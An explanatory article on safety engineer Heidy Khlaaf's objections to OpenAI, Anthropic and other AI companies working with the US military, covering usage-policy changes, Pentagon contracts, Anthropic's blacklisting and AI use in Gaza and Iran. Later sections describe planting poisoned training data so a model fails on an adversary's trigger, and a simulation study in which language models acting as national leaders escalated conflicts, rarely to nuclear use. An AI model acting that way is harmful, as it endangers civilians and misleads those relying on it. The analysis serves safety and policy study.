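# Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of AI companies' military and defense partnerships

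## OpenAI's 2024 policy change and Khlaaf's first objection

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies. She has criticized the way AI companies are moving into military work, mostly on safety grounds. She argues that the companies have not shown their models to be safe enough for such work, and that obeying the law does not make up for this. She first objected in January 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rewrote its rules for customers.

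Safety engineers identify how a system can cause harm in a given use and reduce that risk to an agreed level. Khlaaf worked in traditional safety engineering before moving to AI, and her biography at the AI Now Institute lists safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants. According to a profile on the institute's site, she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, where she worked on Codex, a language model that writes computer code. When OpenAI changed its policy, she was an engineering director at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. The firm was familiar with defense work, and its submission to the White House on AI and national security introduced her alongside a colleague whose work was primarily for the Defense Department. She later moved to the AI Now Institute, where she still worked in November 2026.

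OpenAI made Codex by further training one of its GPT models on public code. GPT models are foundation models, meaning large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. That breadth makes a safety engineer's job harder. An engineer auditing a reactor's control software knows what the software is for and can list the ways it might fail at that, but OpenAI does not know in advance whether its next customer wants help with homework or with a radar. A company can narrow the range of uses through its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models, so deleting a few words from that policy can matter a good deal to a safety engineer.

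### The change of January 10, 2024

Until that day OpenAI banned any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) that the rewritten page still told users not to harm themselves or others, and still gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted the words "military and warfare". The new page also offered customers "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", so long as they complied with the law. The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* opens with that line. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) has one line for that day, which mentions clearer wording and more service-specific guidance but not the military.

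OpenAI gave two reasons. Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", since ordinary users could by then build custom chatbots with its tools. Felix said "Don't harm others" was broad, but people could grasp and apply it in many settings. Felix declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, only that the military, like everyone else, could not use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

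The other reason was that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson said it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such projects, according to Naval Technology's *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools for national security*. In a Bloomberg interview on January 16, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought it ruled out uses OpenAI would welcome, PYMNTS reported. Makanju also mentioned talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans and said the ban on developing weapons would stay, according to Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*.

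The DARPA example justifies the policy change less than OpenAI suggested. DARPA (2023) had named OpenAI as a collaborator in its AI Cyber Challenge on August 9, 2023, five months before the policy changed. The challenge was a two-year contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to make their technology and expertise available to contestants. So the old wording had not kept OpenAI out. Taking part may well have breached the company's own rules, or come close, and fixing that is a fair reason to edit a policy. But an exception for defensive cybersecurity would also have fixed it, and deleting "military and warfare" allowed much more than work on software flaws.

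The old ban had not kept the Defense Department away from OpenAI's models either. In June 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, began offering GPT-4 and GPT-3 to government customers through its cloud service. Data Center Knowledge and Tech Brew's *Microsoft adds OpenAI tools to Azure Government* (2023) both reported that a Defense Department center that collects and shares military research planned to experiment with them. The Intercept also found custom ChatGPT bots that suggested US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork, and noted that OpenAI had refused in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban. The two policies differed less in practice than in the wording Khlaaf compared.

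### What OpenAI already knew

Khlaaf told The Intercept that OpenAI was "well aware of the risk and harms" that military applications of its technology might bring. As evidence, she cited a paper she had written with four OpenAI researchers, based on her time at the company. The Intercept's own statement that the paper "specifically flagged the risk of military use" is partly right.

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues set out the method they had used on Codex. A hazard analysis is a systematic search, before deployment, for the ways a system could cause harm. OpenAI had already described some of the results in the paper that introduced Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). In that paper, Khlaaf and her many co-authors also urged other researchers to make detailed impact analysis a norm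 for major projects.

The method starts by assessing what the model can do. Khlaaf and colleagues admitted that this seems backward, since engineers usually know a system's abilities and typical failures before they begin a risk assessment. Nobody knew these for language models, so the team tested Codex first. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It never wrote correct code for tasks that required several processes to be synchronized, and it could not handle high-level specifications, such as the requirements for an aircraft.

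They then gave each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic, which includes any death) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A table maps each resulting code to a decision. For instance, 1A means stopping operations at once, while 4E needs no review. For the probability levels, the team drew on MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety.

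One hazard in the sample of results that Khlaaf and colleagues published is that "state actors or others" use Codex to build safety-critical systems. In the scenario, someone gives Codex a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system and it writes some of the working parts. Malicious states or political groups could then more easily build systems that could kill civilians and soldiers. Khlaaf and colleagues coded this hazard 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could so far handle only small, tightly specified problems. In their scheme, 1E means acceptable with management review. They proposed limiting how fast and how much users could generate, and continuously re-testing the model. In the text, they also warned that "malicious laymen" might build nuclear or defense technologies that threaten civilians. They judged this risk "not high" for Codex but said it might grow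 as the model advanced.

All of this concerns people building weapons with the help of generated code, and the people in question are villains. The authors did not consider an ordinary army that buys access to a language model to summarize reports or plan supplies. They did list "Defense and Security" among six sources of hazard, but their published findings have headings for the other five and none for that one. (They said that they lacked space for the full list.)

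The paper shows that OpenAI knew of a catastrophic hazard with a military side, since four of the five authors worked at the company, which also posted the paper on its website. But it does not show that OpenAI had studied the uses it was about to permit. The low rating depended entirely on Codex being weak, and by January 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4, a much stronger model. By the paper's logic, someone should have redone the analysis before the rules changed. In OpenAI's statements to The Intercept, Felix cited clarity and useful projects but mentioned no new assessment.

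### Lawful and safe

Khlaaf also said that the old policy clearly disallowed weapons development and warfare, whereas the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Since weapons development and warfare are lawful "to various extents", complying with the law does little to show that a use is safe.

Suppose an army transport office asks a language model to read several hundred pages of bridge surveys and list the weight each bridge can bear. No law forbids this. If the model gets one figure in two hundred wrong, such as listing a limit of 40 tons for a bridge that can bear 20, the office should expect a mistake or two over a few hundred crossings, and the crew of a loaded truck could die. On the scale that Khlaaf and colleagues used for Codex, a death is severity 1. If such an accident is likely to happen now and then, the code is 1C, and the decision is to stop. If an engineer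 checks every figure against the original survey before a truck moves, the accident becomes improbable, the code falls to 1E, and the use is acceptable with management review. The use is equally lawful with or without the check, so a rule based only on lawfulness would not prompt anyone to add it.

The rewritten policy would not clearly have prohibited the case either, because the office is not using a weapon and does not mean to hurt anyone. The old policy's ban on "military" uses would have prohibited it, along with many harmless uses. The old policy also covered activity with a "high risk" of physical harm, which includes accidents. The new ban on using the service "to harm yourself or others" reads more naturally as a ban on deliberate harm.

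Still, The Intercept's summary of Khlaaf's view, "legality over safety", overstates the change. Governments and their contractors can legally develop weapons, but OpenAI continued to forbid it. The rule against injuring others also made no exception for injuries the law permits. The rewrite removed a broad precaution. Neither version required customers to provide evidence that a particular use was safe, which a safety engineer would ask for first.

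The distinction has since become an issue in contracts. The Pentagon began asking AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models, which would prevent a company from restricting a lawful use on moral or technical grounds. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might use the models where they were unreliable or could endanger lives. Anthropic sells the models, but its leaders' concern was nearly the same as the one Khlaaf raised in January 2024.

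### Errors, weapons and civilians

Language models are known for bias and for "hallucination", the invention of plausible false statements. Khlaaf's last claim was that their use in warfare "can only lead to imprecise and biased operations" that would probably add to civilian casualties.

Khlaaf's own research on Codex gave some support to her objection. Codex often suggested functions and variables that did not exist, and a single word in a request could determine whether the answer was right. Khlaaf and her colleagues rated two everyday faults far more urgent than the weapons hazard: code that encodes bias against groups of people, and buggy code produced in response to bugs in the user's own code. Both received a 2B rating, which means unacceptable in their scheme. They also worried that users would trust the output and stop checking it, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel".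 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, shared part of the concern. She cautioned in November 2023 that most AI products on offer "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles.

None of this is evidence from a battlefield, and Khlaaf's "can only" is too strong. A model that helps a clerk fill in procurement forms, or helps a DARPA contestant find a flaw in a water utility's software, will not produce a biased military operation. The harm from an error depends on the task and on who checks the result. Khlaaf's prediction is plausible for intelligence analysis and target selection, but much less so for paperwork.

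Despite the alarm that greeted the change, two facts in The Intercept's report make it unlikely that the new wording put anyone in immediate danger in January 2024. OpenAI kept its ban on weapons, which a reader could miss in Khlaaf's comparison of the two policies. Also, no OpenAI product of the time could plausibly be used to kill someone directly. ChatGPT, for example, could not steer a drone or fire a missile.

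They weaken her argument less than they weaken the headlines, because a model can contribute to a death without firing a weapon. The Intercept noted that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports US combat operations, had openly speculated about using ChatGPT to help its analysts. Khlaaf and colleagues counted false information that leads people or institutions into bad judgments among the losses a language model could cause. An analyst acting on a detail the model invented would fit that definition. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone still lets a company supply the systems around them, such as command and control. She thought it would be "disingenuous" for a company to do that and claim it had no part in weapons. Whether one agrees probably depends on how far from the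 use of a weapon one thinks responsibility extends. That distance matters less to a safety engineer, because an error in command and control can affect the weapon itself.

OpenAI has since reintroduced a form of review. Its policy in force since November 20, 2026 forbids the development, procurement and use of weapons, and forbids national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". By then OpenAI was dealing with the Pentagon directly, on the terms described in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The policy also lets OpenAI grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its rules, case by case. It lists factors that OpenAI considers before making an exception, such as the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, but does not list a hazard analysis.

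## Her responses to later deals, and the companies' case for them

Between November 2024 and July 2025, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI took on work for the US military or opened their models to it. Khlaaf directly criticized one of these deals, OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. She does not seem to have commented on Meta's offer or Anthropic's partnership with Palantir when the companies announced them, and her known comments from 2025 are mostly about the industry as a whole. She returned to particular companies in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who may limit the military's use of a model.

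### Meta and Palantir, November 2024

Meta opened Llama, its family of language models, to US agencies and contractors working on defense and national security. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' weak points. Errors in either use can be deadly, since even one wrong torque setting in a maintenance summary can kill an aircrew.

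Clegg argued that the world would settle on some open source standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not", and that an American standard would be better than a Chinese one. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* noted that the offer departed from Meta's own acceptable use policy. Anyone who downloads Llama can do more or less what they like with it, so Clegg placed the duty to use AI ethically and lawfully on the countries deploying it. Meta extended the offer abroad in 2025 with *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*.

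Anthropic made a different deal. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, announced that it would offer them Anthropic's Claude models. According to Gizmodo's *Palantir Adds an AI Company to Its Arsenal*, Palantir promised that the models would help review documents, process large amounts of data and make "informed decisions in time-sensitive situations". It was unclear how close those decisions would come to killing people, and the Defense Department is exempt from the rules that make other agencies disclose how they use AI. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reported that, by public accounts, Claude became the first large language model to run inside classified systems.

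Anthropic had already said in June 2024 that it might exempt some agencies from parts of its usage policy so they could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving advance warning of military action. Unlike Meta, which left the limits to governments, Anthropic said it would not waive its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking, or designing and using weapons.

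### Anduril, December 2024

A month later OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership that would begin with defenses against drones. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's drone-threat data to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, said the work would help operators make faster and more accurate decisions under pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would help keep citizens "safe and free" and that OpenAI supported US-led efforts to make AI uphold democratic values.

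Khlaaf told MIT Technology Review that "defensive weapons are still indeed weapons". She also said that OpenAI's pivot meant accepting military activity as the Pentagon sees fit.

Her first remark points to a real tension, because OpenAI's policy still banned developing or using weapons and stated no exception for defensive ones. One could reply that shooting down an unmanned aircraft hurts nobody, but that addresses the system's intended use better than the risk that it hits the wrong target. In 2003 a US Patriot battery, built for air defense, mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and killed both crew. A system that responds "in real time" leaves a person little chance to catch such a mistake.

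Her second remark went beyond what the deal covered. The partners had named an initial purpose, which an engineer could analyze and test, and OpenAI had not given the Pentagon a general license. In 2026, the Pentagon asked for something close to one.

### The 2025 contracts

In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a one-year, $200 million contract, the company's first with the Pentagon. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* said the work could range from military healthcare to cyber defense. In July Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to contract documents quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

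In their public justifications, Google said its AI would help the department address "defense challenges" and work more efficiently, and a Pentagon spokesperson said soldiers needed modern technology to defeat modern threats. Unlike the Anduril announcement, neither statement identified a task, which leaves little for a hazard analysis to examine.

Khlaaf discussed the industry's turn to defense in September 2025 on Decoder, The Verge's technology podcast. In the introduction, which the AI Now Institute republished, the host listed the Anduril deal, the Palantir partnership and the new contracts, and said Khlaaf thought some leading companies were "far too cavalier about deploying generative AI in high-risk scenarios". The host also wanted to ask what military-grade AI would mean for people seeking chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a risk the companies say increasingly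 worries them. Khlaaf objected to a specific contract term, a clause on forecasting risks, only after The Intercept obtained the papers in 2026.

### The case for working with the military

The companies assume that rival armies will adopt AI whatever American firms do. In explaining its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI wrote that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. If they are right, a company that refuses leaves its own country's soldiers with worse tools, and perhaps leaves the work to a supplier that worries less about errors, without keeping AI out of war.

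This argument is strongest for drone defense. A soldier under attack from a cheap drone may have seconds to react, and a model that spots the drone sooner could save that soldier's life. Anyone who demands proof of safety before deployment has to count the deaths that waiting would cause as well as those the model might cause. Safety engineers routinely make such comparisons, so Khlaaf has no grounds in her own discipline to dismiss this one.

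OpenAI also argues that because AI is so important, "the only good path forward requires deep collaboration" between its developers and the democratic process. On this view, an elected government, answerable to voters and courts, has a better claim than a private company to decide how the country defends itself.

Khlaaf has answered the race argument without tying her answer to any of these deals. In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech enters the war business*, she called the appeal to the national interest "a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding". In the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she said the idea of an arms race with China was helping the industry "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications" and win favors by promising "unsubstantiated technologies".

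The charge about motive does little to refute the companies' case, since a company can want money and power and still sell a drone defense that works. The word "unsubstantiated" is more damaging, because both the race argument and the argument about protecting soldiers assume that the models work. An army gains no advantage over China by rushing to adopt a tool that misleads it.

The companies also argue that a supplier who takes part can set limits, a claim the Pentagon tested in 2026. Scientific American reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company will help defend the country in any way that does not make it "more like our autocratic adversaries".

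### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had already annoyed White House officials in September 2025 by declining requests from contractors who worked with federal law enforcement. It would not make an exception for certain tasks, including surveillance of US citizens, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*.

On January 3, 2026, US special forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude through Palantir, although Semafor said Claude played no meaningful role. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who later made the case against Anthropic, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

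That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused two days later, keeping Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. He objected partly on technical grounds, writing that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", in a statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

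Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*. President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products within six months. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more often associated with foreign adversaries.

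The Pentagon's worry had some basis. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work when needed, and military planners told Semafor they feared discovering a supplier's restriction partway through an operation. But a customer with that worry can buy from someone else, and Hegseth went well beyond that.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

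On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require bad motives, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk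 the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition appears to be still pending as of early December 2026. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

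### The limits OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It seemed to have obtained the same limits that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for wanting. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

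The contract is looser than that list. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) pointed out that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". OpenAI answers that later changes cannot loosen the contract because it refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, but the memo came before the signing.

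The first version was also weak on surveillance. It restricted "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' "private information", but the government can lawfully buy a great deal of data from brokers. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Fortune, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that analyzing enough of this data with AI could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. Negotiation had therefore added a limit that the law did not impose, although it covers only intentional tracking.

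OpenAI's technical controls probably matter more than its red lines. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, so a drone that must fly without a connection cannot depend on them. It also runs its own safety filters and has security-cleared engineers working with the military. The contract cites a Pentagon directive requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to pass "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment, which is close to what a safety engineer would ask for. But none of these measures clearly covers a cloud model that suggests targets for an officer to approve.

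OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* calls this an "enforcement paradox", and the appeals court's ruling has since made the problem more acute. A supplier that withdraws its model in a dispute does what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, which gives it a power over the model's behavior much like the one the court's majority considered risky in Anthropic's hands. OpenAI is in a safer position than Anthropic mainly because it agreed to "all lawful purposes". Altman described the difference more mildly in Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), saying Anthropic may have wanted "more operational control than we did".

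On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the department described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

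### Khlaaf on "safety theater"

These events support much of what Khlaaf said in 2024. She warned then that legal compliance was replacing safety, and two years later the Pentagon made lawfulness its standard for AI contracts. Her remark about accepting military activity as the Pentagon sees fit describes the May agreements fairly well. It is only partly true of OpenAI, which obtained some restrictions, and it does not describe Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Suppliers can set limits, but the Pentagon has shown that it may punish a company that insists on them.

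Khlaaf gives Anthropic little credit for insisting on red lines. In a comment published by the AI Now Institute, she wrote that the company's "safety theater" was driving the debate, and that attention to red lines was hiding the real problem, which is that the models are unreliable. Decision-support systems can propose targets for a person to approve. She says that this approval is often the only practical difference between them and autonomous weapons, and that the person is prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting what a machine suggests. She therefore argues that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support and for the drone-swarming technology it had made proposals for.

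This is too hasty as a general rule. How reliable a tool must be depends on what catches its errors, and an officer with time, independent evidence and the authority to say no will catch many of them. Officers who approve targets often have none of these. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told Scientific American that militaries can come to rely on AI to choose targets, and that how thoroughly anyone vets those targets is a separate question. He was discussing Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly produced huge target lists for human approval. If an officer has one minute per name, approval removes little of the risk, and Khlaaf's conclusion follows.

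Her charge of "theater" is harder to defend. The refusal did bring Anthropic some good publicity, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in app downloads for the first time. But few companies would keep up a performance that harmed them this much, and Amodei's stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons was the same as Khlaaf's. Her criticism of where Anthropic drew the line is stronger. Its ban depends on whether a human takes part in choosing and attacking a target, but doesn't specify how much time and evidence that person must have.

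## Are commercial AI models fit for military use?

Khlaaf's doubts about decision support go back to *Mind the Gap*, a paper she published in October 2024, before most of the deals. She wrote it with Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. *Mind the Gap* argues that armed forces may need to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial foundation models, partly because the models can give wrong answers, but mostly because people could exploit the data inside them.

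### Personal data and tampering

AI companies train their models on data they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, much of it about private people. Details that help an advertiser find a customer can also help an army find and track targets, work the military calls intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

The three authors then argue that nobody can reliably remove this data from a model. An outsider can recover pieces of it by questioning the model, without seeing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" a person's data, but a 2024 study the authors cite found that this can make the data easier to reconstruct. They conclude that a hostile government with access to a public model could use it to watch or target the civilians whose data it was trained on. They want policymakers to consider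 keeping personal data out of training and extending US limits on selling such data abroad so that they also cover models trained on it.

The last step is the weakest. A model retains only scattered fragments about most people, while an army trying to find where someone sleeps can use drones, phone records and location data bought from brokers. In one of the paper's most concrete examples, someone ran photographs of strangers through a face-search service and gave the resulting web addresses to a language model, which inferred each person's name and job. The model mainly sorted information that the search had found, so cleaner training data would probably not have prevented this.

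Their security argument is stronger. Builders of military and safety-critical systems must keep a record of where every part came from and who worked on it, which engineers call traceability. The buyer of a commercial model gets no such record. The model's training data includes a large part of the web, and workers whom the buyer cannot identify rated its answers. An adversary could plant misleading material where a company will collect it, or corrupt the ratings, so that the model later fails in circumstances the adversary chooses. Attackers can also craft inputs that bypass a finished model's restrictions. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who wrote in 2023 that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The researchers suggest that governments look into building military-only models, but warn that these would still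 make mistakes and could still leak their training data.

A model with a planted flaw could pass every ordinary test and fail only when an enemy triggers the flaw. Running the model on a classified network gives partial protection because the enemy cannot type into it directly. But an ISTAR system reads what the enemy writes and watches what the enemy does, so the enemy can use either to trigger the flaw. The authors overstate the risk when they write that attackers can always find methods that work on every existing model. They also give no example of anyone corrupting a military model this way, so they establish that the hazard exists but not how likely it is.

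### CBRN weapons and ISTAR

*Mind the Gap* also criticizes the priorities of US policy on dangerous AI, which in 2023 and 2024 focused on whether a model might help someone make CBRN weapons, such as nerve gas or an engineered virus. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Other proposals would have limited the release of model weights. The authors objected that almost no model at the time passed the main threshold, that developers could match large models with much less computing power, and that neither measure addressed personal data. An army could use a model to draw up target lists without triggering either measure.

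Companies were already pitching foundation models for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Microsoft had suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers see the battlefield, and Primer, a defense contractor, advertised a system that wrote targeting reports from public sources. The authors called the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) danger "hypothetical" and said the fixation on it had hidden uses that already endangered civilians' lives.

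This is a fair description of AI policy at the time, but less so of the wider debate, since diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for about ten years. Hypothetical harms can also be large, and an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting error. But an AI company can refuse to help a stranger make nerve gas without losing any business, whereas limits on ISTAR restrict a paying customer. That gives companies a reason to prefer talking about chemical and biological weapons, whether or not it explains what they did.

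The paper is a review with no experiments, and it does not measure how often a foundation model gets a target wrong. Its evidence of civilian deaths comes from Gaza, where Israel used Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy. The paper acknowledges that none of these systems is a foundation model, but calls them a precedent. They are a reasonable precedent for how officers treat a machine's suggestions. At one stage Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets, and an Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The evidence from Gaza tells us little about how often GPT or Claude would err.

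Khlaaf and her co-authors cite one experiment on foundation models themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in simulations that opened with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

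The study had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show that models escalate more than human leaders would. The models it tested are also about three years old. Its findings are more relevant to a government that lets a model choose its strategy than to one that uses a model to sort intelligence. Rivera and colleagues thought advising human leaders was a more likely and safer use, but they warned that busy leaders might come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought.

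### Gaza

Four months after *Mind the Gap*, the Associated Press published evidence that the Israeli military was using commercial AI models in a war. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) drew on internal company data and interviews with Israeli officers. It reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Khlaaf told the reporters that the findings were the first confirmation of commercial AI models "directly being used in warfare". She said they had enormous implications for technology's role in "unethical and unlawful warfare".

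An Israeli intelligence officer said that the military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and that analysts then searched the text, for instance for people giving each other directions. They could compare the results with Israel's own targeting systems to find a location. So commercial software supplied material for targeting, while a separate Israeli system helped choose the targets. "Directly" is a fair, if slightly strong, word for this. Usage figures are not enough to determine whether a particular strike was unlawful.

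Even a translation error can kill someone. One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues about targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, sometimes invents sentences, including violent ones. But the data did not show which OpenAI models Israel used, and the officer did not name the translation software, so the mistakes cannot be traced to OpenAI. The Israeli military said that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which bought the models through Microsoft. Three months later, Microsoft confirmed that it had provided AI for the war but denied that the technology had been used to harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

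### Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to the Wall Street Journal, US Central Command used Claude anyway for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*).

Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one screen. Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders using the two together could ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a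 Washington Post report relayed by OODA Loop, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, by the White House's count.

These accounts leave open whether Claude proposed targets itself or summarized reports on targets that other software had found. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive guide made with Khlaaf's institute, distinguishes the kinds of AI that armies use. Language models translate messages and sort social media posts, while other software recognizes objects in images or scores a person's likely ties to an enemy force. An error in any of them could pass unnoticed into the next.

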